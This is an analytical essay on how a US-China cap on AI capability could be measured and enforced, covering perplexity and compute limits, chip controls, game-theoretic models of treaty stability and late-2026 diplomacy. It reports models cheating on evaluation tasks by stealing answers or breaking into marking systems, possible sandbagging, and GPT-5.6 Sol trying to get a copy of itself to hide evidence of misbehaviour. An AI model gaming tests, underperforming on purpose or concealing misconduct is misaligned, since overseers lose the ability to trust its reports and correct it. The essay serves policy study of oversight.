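If a treaty had set the limit at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied under the usual method and exceeded the limit under the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged the model to be not much more capable than other leading models, but based this on the general trend in AI progress and on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

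In a dispute, the developer could reasonably argue that stealing the answer does not show that a model can do the task. Its rival could reasonably reply that breaking into a marking system shows that the model can break into systems, which is one of the abilities a cap is meant to limit. The treaty would have to settle in advance how to count such results. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so testers could raise or lower the result without meaning to.

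Time horizon estimates are uncertain for reasons besides cheating. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A four-hour limit would have fallen inside that range.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. It warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator enforcing a cap would need the power to publish findings the developer dislikes.

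### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposal would avoid some of these problems by measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how well it does tasks. Testers take text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token, or piece of text, that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 20 per cent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609. Their average, 0.80, is the figure OpenAI would report, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Training by imitation minimises the same average, but OpenAI measures it on text the model has never seen.

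OpenAI measures its base models on a fixed snapshot of its own code before reinforcement learning (RL), according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table combines the figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* with later reports. The third column is e^(−log-perplexity), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

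| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Newer models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
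| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that perplexity still separates today's models, whereas the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4. Since most new abilities come from better pretraining, he thinks perplexity could serve as a common measure of general intelligence, however much of the research AI is doing. Measuring it on private code also keeps the test out of the training data. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training AI, gives this as the reason OpenAI moved away from public benchmarks while developing GPT-4.5.

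Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki considers this urgent because AI could set off a rush of pretraining advances as early as 2027. But his essay, like OpenAI's later proposal, sets no first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

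Boaz Barak, the sceptic of long-range AI strategy who now works at OpenAI, has summarised the argument that clever ideas lower a measurable number, a lower number means a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas. He thinks it would be unwise for developers to race through this loop until their models are too capable for them to monitor and control.

### What perplexity misses

A model's log-perplexity depends partly on how its developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 200 for each. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use.

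Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total by the length of the text, so both models in the example score 200 / (0.693 × 1,000) ≈ 0.29. Microsoft has already published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of splitting text, and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

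A cap measured in bits per byte would still depend on the choice of test text. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that test data is a mixture of different kinds of writing, even when researchers report one number for all of it. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.6 on code and 1.8 on poetry would score 0.72 on a mixture with nine tokens of code for each token of poetry, and 1.2 on an equal mixture. The United States and China would have to agree on the mixture and keep the text secret from developers trying to pass the test.

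Perplexity also leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart although they were released almost three years apart, as thezvi observes. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. On Epoch AI's index of many tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 137 in September 2024, and GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025. Models without reasoning gained only about 6 points a year, according to a separate Epoch AI article. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over nearly three years.

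A limit would also give developers a reason to make the score worse. A developer could put less code in its pretraining data, which would raise the base model's log-perplexity on OpenAI's test, and then use RL to teach the model to program. Customers would get a strong programmer despite the base model's weak score.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity can be the less accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent on eight questions and 45 per cent on the other two, so it gets eight right with a log-perplexity of 0.64. The second gives the right answer a probability of 95 per cent on seven questions and 40 per cent on the other three, so it gets only seven right but has a lower log-perplexity of 0.31.

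thezvi also doubts how much of the connection between perplexity and ability is causal, because nearly everything about AI systems has been improving at once. According to his account, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took the measurements may have affected the shape of its curve. thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so nobody knows what a limit of 0.70 would prevent. Nor does any score mark human level.

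Pachocki also acknowledges that log-perplexity can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and that nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that floor, he expects smaller improvements in the score to mean larger gains in ability. Enforcing a limit near the floor would require distinguishing between very similar scores, which is hard to do with a small test set.

Perplexity would still be useful alongside tests of ability. If a base model predicted text unusually well but the finished system did badly on tasks, a regulator would have reason to suspect sandbagging. If a developer published scores for its successive models, measured the same way each time, they would also reveal sudden progress, even before anyone agreed on how to compare companies. Anthropic has not published its scores. thezvi thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December,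 when the quiet period after its public share sale ends.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to observe than ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 advanced chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips would use 280 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines.

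The trouble is that developers need less computing power every year to reach the same ability. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the amount falls by a factor of about three a year. To keep ability constant, a regulator would have to cut the limit at the same rate:

limit after t years = first limit / 3^t

After three years, a training run that originally needed 200,000 chips would need a 27th as many, about 7,400, and use 10 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Barnett adds that better methods for spreading training across many sites could also make large runs harder to detect.

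A cap on computing power might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, because researchers need computers to try out new ideas, but many past innovations needed little computing power. Barnett used published papers to estimate how much computing power it took to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing power that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a single server. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips.

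Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He may have underestimated the compute that innovations need, because he counted only experiments that appeared in papers, which leaves out failures and many later tests at full scale. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute, so they might manage more than his estimates suggest. He had no data on secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI, and he did not study innovations in RL or other later training.

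The computing power used to develop each innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 chips. A cap at that level might then slow research, but it would be 10 to 100 times below the computing power developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

A cap on pretraining compute alone could miss improvements made in other ways. Epoch AI estimates, as Transformer reports, that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and put more of its effort into cheaper ways to improve the model. A limit set between the two amounts would have banned GPT-4.5 but permitted GPT-5.

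### Limits on training methods

To check a method cap, inspectors would need the training records, because they cannot tell from a finished model exactly how its developer trained it. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code used between them. An inspector could then check these records by picking one interval, rerunning the training from the earlier copy and seeing whether it produces the later one.

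If a developer used a forbidden method in a share f of the intervals, an inspector who reruns k random intervals will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the intervals contain forbidden training, the inspector has a 63 per cent chance of finding it with 100 checks and a 95 per cent chance with 300. But a developer who wanted to cheat would run the forbidden training on other computers and leave it out of the records. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the developer's chips as well as its files.

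Inspectors would also need to know where the training data came from, because a developer could secretly train one model with reinforcement learning and then train the declared model to imitate its answers. The declared model's records would show only permitted imitation.

Resident evaluators, who work inside a company for months, could notice some of this. They can talk to staff, see which computers are busy and watch how the company uses its unreleased models. METR argues that testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that finding out takes deep access to the company's internal systems. For example, OpenAI told METR about incidents from internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had found and reported these incidents. It says it would worry more if future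 models showed far fewer such problems, since those models might only have learned to hide them.

A resident evaluator depends on the company for access and perhaps for the right to publish. In thezvi's view, access has already fallen short of what was promised. METR redacted parts of its public report on Anthropic. A government could solve this dependence domestically by giving evaluators legal powers. If the United States and China hosted each other's evaluators, they would face the transparency-security trade-off, because the evaluators would learn how the other side builds its models. Pachocki's plan for companies to check one another's safety claims has a milder form of this problem, because rivals know best where to look and also gain most from what they find.

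### Controls built into chips

Chips could report how developers use them, which might reveal less than a resident evaluator would. In one design Barnett describes, a chip counts the operations it performs and stops working once it uses up an allowance. In the other, a central register lists every AI chip and is used to check where each one is.

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the reply, which gives

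distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × reply time / 2

If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look nearer. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip that signs its replies, and someone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine.

Location checks are closer to practical use than operation counters. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The software may help a company find stolen chips, but a smuggler would not install it. Counters that rivals would trust are still mostly proposals, and they would have to withstand tampering by an owner who had the chip in a laboratory for months. Millions of chips already in use lack such counters, and governments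 would probably phase in new chips as old ones wore out, so full coverage would take years.

Counting operations also doesn't show what they are for. RL uses much of its computing power to generate attempts at problems, and this looks much like answering customers' questions. A limit on total operations low enough to prevent secret RL might also shut down an ordinary chatbot business.

### Responding to a breach

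A fine deters a developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is larger than the gain from cheating. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cap ability, lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion, that is at most £1.5 billion. If breaking a cap would bring in £10 billion and the regulator catches half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed £20 billion, or 40 per cent of turnover.

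Deterring a government is harder. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. It could make a public promise that carried a penalty if broken, but the penalty would have to outweigh what even an aggressive government expected to gain. Sums that look large now might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if their own country appeared to benefit. A later government might also have different aims. The same problems apply to a promise not to build superhuman AI.

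Cutting off chip supplies might enforce a cap better than fines, at least for a while, because a country that breaks the cap still needs chips and few companies can make the best ones. But a supplier cannot take back chips it has already sold, and the threat does little to deter a country that makes its own.

A breach of the cap may be impossible to reverse. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, navies could scrap a battleship while their rivals watched. A model with a trillion parameters may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No inspector can prove that a developer has deleted every copy, and the developer's staff would still remember how they trained the model.

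Theft raises the same difficulty. Spies would gain less from stealing a capped model than an uncapped one, which is an argument for caps. But many developers use filters that run alongside the model to limit what customers can do, and a thief could run the model without them. A cap therefore has to apply to the model without its safeguards. METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards, and a regulator would need the same access to check a cap.

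Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer cannot enforce a limit after release. Hindustan Times questions whether open-model developers would accept a shared perplexity cap. Open models are easier to check, however, because any researcher can measure their perplexity or test them for as long as needed without the developer's permission. A government could require a long public review before a developer releases the parameters, but it could not recall them if somebody found a way past the limit a year later.

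How long a breach can stay hidden matters because rivals need time to respond. Nobody has enforced a cap of this kind, so the durations below are rough judgements.

| Type of cap | What inspectors observe | How it fails | How long a breach could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, by task scores | Results on secret tasks, compared with people | Poor elicitation, sandbagging, upgrades after the test | Until the next test, or indefinitely if the system hides its ability |
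| Performance, by perplexity | How well the base model predicts unseen text | Gains from RL and reasoning, or a changed mix of training data | Months if the model stays inside the company; gains from RL may never show |
| Inputs, by size of training run | Buildings, power use, perhaps counters on chips | Better algorithms, training spread over many sites | Weeks to months for a giant run, indefinitely for a small one |
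| Inputs, by number of chips | Sales records, a chip register, location checks | Smuggling, chips rented abroad, better algorithms | Months to years |
| Method | Training records, reruns, resident evaluators | Unrecorded training, imitation of a secret stronger model | Until an audit or a leak, possibly years |
| Any of these, for an open model | The published parameters | Further training by anyone who downloads it | Days to weeks for the original, indefinitely for modified copies |

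## When would a mutual cap hold without an outside enforcer?

No court or police force could make the United States or China obey a cap. A deal between them would last only while each government expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show the conditions such a deal would need.

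### Four payoffs

Suppose two countries have agreed to a cap, and each decides every month whether to keep it. The table shows what a country gets, depending on its own choice and its rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps the cap | R = 6 | S = 0 |
| Country breaks the cap | T = 10 | P = 2 |

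If the countries chose only once, each would do better by breaking the cap. It would get 10 instead of 6 if the other kept the cap, and 2 instead of 0 if the other broke it. Both would therefore break it and get 2, although both could have had 6 by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the usual argument that a cap cannot last.

Repeating the choice changes the sums, because a country that cheats now may lose the benefits of the deal later. Let d be the weight a government puts on next month compared with this month, so that with d = 0.9 a gain next month is worth 90 per cent as much as the same gain now. Suppose a country can cheat for k months before its rival notices, and the rival then races for good. Over all future months, the totals are

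keeping the cap: R / (1 − d)

breaking the cap: (T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k) / (1 − d)

Keeping the cap pays at least as well when

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 4/8 = 0.5. So d must be at least 0.50 if the rival notices after one month, 0.84 if it notices after four, and 0.94 if it notices after twelve.

These conditions are less demanding than they look. The term d^k is the weight a government puts on the month when its cheating is discovered. A government that could hide a breach for a year would still keep to the cap if it valued next year at least half as much as this one.

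But d also has to account for the chance that the deal will end for some other reason, such as an election. If a government discounts each month by 1 per cent and sees a 5 per cent chance each month that the deal will collapse anyway, d is 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94. Over twelve months the weight falls to about 0.48, which is slightly too low.

### Breakout

The rule works only if the rival can still respond once it notices the cheating. If the cheater's secret AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage before the rival can respond, the cheater gets 10 a month forever instead of 6, and the rule fails no matter how patient the government is.

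Between these extremes, breakout might win everything only with some probability w. The condition becomes

d^k ≥ (T − R) / ((1 − w) × (T − P))

The table shows the smallest d that keeps the deal alive.

| Chance that breakout wins everything | Rival notices after 1 month | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
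| 50% or more | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

A cap at human level may be easier to break than a cap at the frontier, because developers already know how to build stronger systems and would only have to start again. A rival could restart just as quickly, though, so the cheater's advantage would depend mostly on how long the cheating stayed hidden.

### Trust and false alarms

S, the payoff for being the only one to keep the cap, matters when a country doubts whether its rival will keep the cap at all. Suppose d is 0.95 and each country either keeps the cap or cheats from the first day. If cheating is detected after four months, a country should keep the cap as long as it sees at least a 13 per cent chance that its rival will too. If detection takes twelve months, it needs to see at least about a 74 per cent chance. Slow detection therefore makes a deal harder to start as well as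 to keep.

Mistakes can also end a deal that both sides are keeping. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and both then race permanently, the deal is worth an average of about 4.1 a month instead of 6, which removes half its benefit over racing. With a 1 per cent chance, it is worth about 5.4.

Suspending the deal temporarily instead of ending it would reduce the harm from such mistakes. If d is 0.95 and cheating is detected after four months, six months of racing followed by a return to the cap is enough to deter it. A government would have to believe that its rival would return to the cap afterwards.

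### When racing endangers everyone

So far the only danger has been falling behind. Suppose breaking the cap also carries a chance q of losing control of AI, which would lower each country's payoff by 100. A country that breaks the cap while its rival keeps it then has an expected payoff of 10 − 100q. If q exceeds 4 per cent, that is less than the 6 it would get by keeping the cap, so keeping it is the better choice even in a single round, without inspections or the threat of retaliation.

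This result assumes the rival keeps the cap. If the rival is already racing, whether a country should join depends on how the risks combine. If each racer adds its own 4 per cent risk, a country that joins the race gains 2 and adds an expected loss of 4, so it should still hold back. If the risk is the same whether one country races or both do, holding back gives up the gain of 2 without making anyone safer. Each country would then keep the cap if it expected the other to, and race if it expected the other to race.

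Smaller dangers can also help a cap hold. If racing by either side carries a 2 per cent risk each month, T falls from 10 to 8 and P from 2 to 0. The condition becomes d^k ≥ 2/8, and a government that could hide its cheating for twelve months would need a d of 0.89 instead of 0.94.

Whether the cap holds depends on the danger that governments perceive. A leader who rates the harm from losing control at 20 instead of 100 will break the cap unless the risk of losing control is above 20 per cent.

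### Published models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 to 1, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of precautions. When two teams know each other's skill, the leader does best by choosing

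precautions = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1, where enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, it takes two fifths.

Armstrong and his co-authors also find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. Inspectors' reports would help a cap last, but if it collapsed, the reports would have shown each side how close the race was, and both might take more risks.

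Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would be as powerful as advocates of racing believe, a race also brings the greatest risk of war between great powers and of losing control. Racing while the other country holds back (T) would then be worse than mutual restraint (R), so mutual restraint would be the best outcome for both countries, and each would need only to trust that the other sees this. Their argument is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to be very useful but not decisive, because that government would see less danger in racing.

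Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a disaster would have to be before self-interest led countries to pause. They assume that a country which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that pauses takes no such risk but becomes less likely to win. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. If a rival is pausing, a country should pause as well when

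C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1

where W is how much the loser gives up, from 0 to 1, s is the chance that racing ends safely (0.85), and p is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B is the advantage from racing, equal to (1 − s) divided by σ, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the cost at which a country should pause even if its rival races. The table applies both formulas to four situations.

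| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 | Either, depending on trust |
| Same, but more doubt about the technology (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 | Either, depending on trust |
| Same as the first, but a smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 | Either, depending on trust |
| One country well ahead (W = 1, σ = 0.1, lead of 0.2) | 1.4 | 3.6 | The leader pauses and the follower races |

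In the first situation, a mutual pause is stable only if disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Extinction would far exceed that, so the result mostly depends on whether leaders believe a 15 per cent risk is realistic. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

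Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of several AI safety institutes. This evidence is mixed at best, since Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. They concede that competition still dominates.

Roussel and colleagues' model supports a temporary pause better than a permanent cap. When both countries pause, one of them still eventually wins and builds superintelligence safely, which a cap at human level would prevent. The model also has each country choose only once, so it leaves out detection and retaliation. They expect that in a longer game, countries would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead.

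### Unequal leads and side payments

In the last row of the table, the leader pauses while the follower keeps going, because a pause is the follower's best chance to catch up. The repeated game has a similar problem if a cap freezes the leader's advantage. Suppose the United States gets 6 a month from the cap and 4 from racing, because it expects to stay ahead. China gets 3 from the cap and 2 from racing. If either could get 10 by cheating, the rule requires d^k of at least 4/6 ≈ 0.67 for the United States and 7/8 ≈ 0.88 for China.

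A side payment could even this out. If the United States gave China benefits worth 0.7 a month for as long as the cap lasted, the requirements would become 0.78 and 0.79. China, the more reluctant country, would then need less patience than before, though the United States would need more. Advanced chips would be attractive to China as payment, but they would also help it cheat. Lower tariffs would not have this drawback.

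In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI industry to encourage a mutual deal. In effect, Washington would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. Cutting off chips is the most obvious way to throttle the industry, and restrictions on other trade could add pressure.

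If throttling would reduce China's payoff from racing from 2 to 0, the requirement for China falls from 0.88 to 7/10 = 0.70, and the United States loses nothing as long as the threat works. The requirement falls only if China can avoid the throttling by keeping the cap. If the United States throttles China whatever it does, all of China's payoffs drop by 2 and the requirement is (8 − 1) / (8 − 0), which is still 0.88, so permanent restrictions may slow China down but give it no extra reason to accept a limit.

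US export controls on chips looked permanent in late 2026. Trump's administration tightened its chip rules days before he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and American officials insisted that the controls were not up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the newspaper that the controls were the main obstacle to China's AI progress. Easing them is therefore probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer, and it has declined to offer it.

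China can also restrict exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. If each side can hurt the other, both have more to lose from ending a deal. But each may also use its threats in disputes unrelated to AI, so a quarrel over tariffs could end the cap.

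### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of punishment in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a country to sabotage the AI projects of a rival it sees nearing dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, neither country would try to dominate. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

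Sabotage could work where the repeated game fails, because it stops breakout before the cheater wins. Suppose a cheater whose project the rival destroys ends up with −5 instead of 10. In a single round, if the rival finds and destroys the project with probability m, cheating pays less than keeping the cap when

10 × (1 − m) − 5 × m < 6

which is true once m exceeds 4/15, or 27 per cent.

The threat of sabotage must also be believable. Suppose an attack has an even chance of working and a 3 per cent chance of starting a war that would do the victim 100 units of harm. If the breach would do the victim 4 units of harm, an attack prevents 2 on average but adds 3 through the risk of war, so the victim would put up with the breach. If the breach would do 50 units of harm, an attack prevents 25 on average, which outweighs the risk of war. Sabotage can therefore deter a bid for dominance but not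 a small violation, such as a system that beats engineers by a few points on an agreed test. It would protect a high limit much better than a limit at human level.

Researchers disagree about how likely such attacks are. In their survey of the debate, Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who consider preventive war unlikely, at the other. They also criticise a later paper by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, which claims that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, for not considering whether a state could earn that trust.

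Sabotage also has practical weaknesses as a deterrent. Nuclear deterrence works because surviving warheads can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is. A developer can also spread training over several sites or copy its model elsewhere. And a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, which would make any agreed cap harder to verify.

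### More than two players

Each additional member makes a deal more fragile because any member might leave. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance a year of leaving for its own reasons, one departure ends the deal, and governments discount the future by 5 per cent a year. If cheating takes two years to detect, d^k is about 0.74 with two members, above the 0.5 required. With ten members it is about 0.32, which is too low for the deal to hold.

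An agreement between only the United States and China would also allow other countries to catch up and then pass the cap. García Herrero (2026) argues in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, is not part of the conversation. Two members might be enough for a few years. Roussel and colleagues model only two countries, but they expect a pause to become harder to sustain as more countries join the race.

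Governments also contain players with their own aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration competes with the other party as well as with China, and that there is a presidential election every four years. A limit that would bring benefits in ten years may lose the administration votes within two.

### Proving restraint

A country that intends to keep a cap still has to convince its rival that it will. In their work on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals, where a country loses something by making or breaking a promise, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the promise difficult or impossible to break.

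A costly signal works if an honest country would send it and a dishonest one would not. For example, moving troops to a border is expensive, so it shows that a government is serious. This is difficult with AI because the gain from cheating may be so large. An honest country that gains 4 from a deal might spend up to 4 to prove itself, but a country that expects to gain 50 by cheating would spend that much to look honest too.

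Foreclosure guarantees avoid this problem. A government might give up the chips it would need for a secret training run, or accept hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain abilities. Patell and Guest suggest considering such hardware, as well as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how models behave. The hardware would give better assurance than the documents, which a government can quietly rewrite.

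A rival may not need complete proof to refrain from extreme measures. It may doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would want to use it, and each doubt reduces how much reassurance it needs. The reassurance also has to last only until the balance of power changes. Patell and Guest cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States at times chose nuclear forces that favoured stability over the ability to win a nuclear war.

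For a mutual cap to hold, each government must also make its companies comply. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's work on Go to American state power, although DeepMind belonged to a private company. A promise from the US government would therefore mean little to the Chinese government if Google or OpenAI could ignore it.

### Conditions in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a cap. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and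 the Chinese one uses "AI".

In November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Shenzhen talks would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of testing methods. The Los Angeles Times found that the talks before the summit produced few tangible results, and the summit produced no major breakthrough. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI.

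An alert channel would help with false alarms, since a government could explain an incident before its rival treated it as an attack or a breach. It would not expose cheating, because a cheater would not report itself. Shared testing methods could eventually give the two countries a common way to measure a limit. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, want to keep the dialogue technical, so that it does not become an arms control negotiation, and to exclude export controls. Excluding them might protect the talks from other disputes, but it would also remove the bargaining chip that China values most.

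Trump's public statements suggest that his view of the payoffs makes a cap unlikely. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". In a race like that, where whoever breaks out takes everything, repeated play cannot sustain a deal. He has also called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and opposes rules that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he thinks the danger is small, he has little reason to hold back for safety.

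Others in American politics and business see more danger. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite 2025 polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

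China says it wants specialised AI for its industries, not a general superintelligence. If that is true, it would gain little by cheating. With T, the payoff from cheating, at 7 instead of 10, the minimum d^k falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But the United States cannot easily confirm China's aims, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. If the United States gave up its lead, it would be relying on Beijing to restrain Chinese companies.

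The presidents' friendly relationship is also a weak basis for a long agreement. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two of them would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will push for tighter chip controls and that the dispute will last into the 2028 presidential election. When deciding whether to keep a cap, the Chinese government would have to consider that Trump's successor might abandon it.

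Within the United States, the closest thing to a mutual agreement is the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It covers controls on AI systems but does not limit their ability. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a timetable at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

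| Deadline | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

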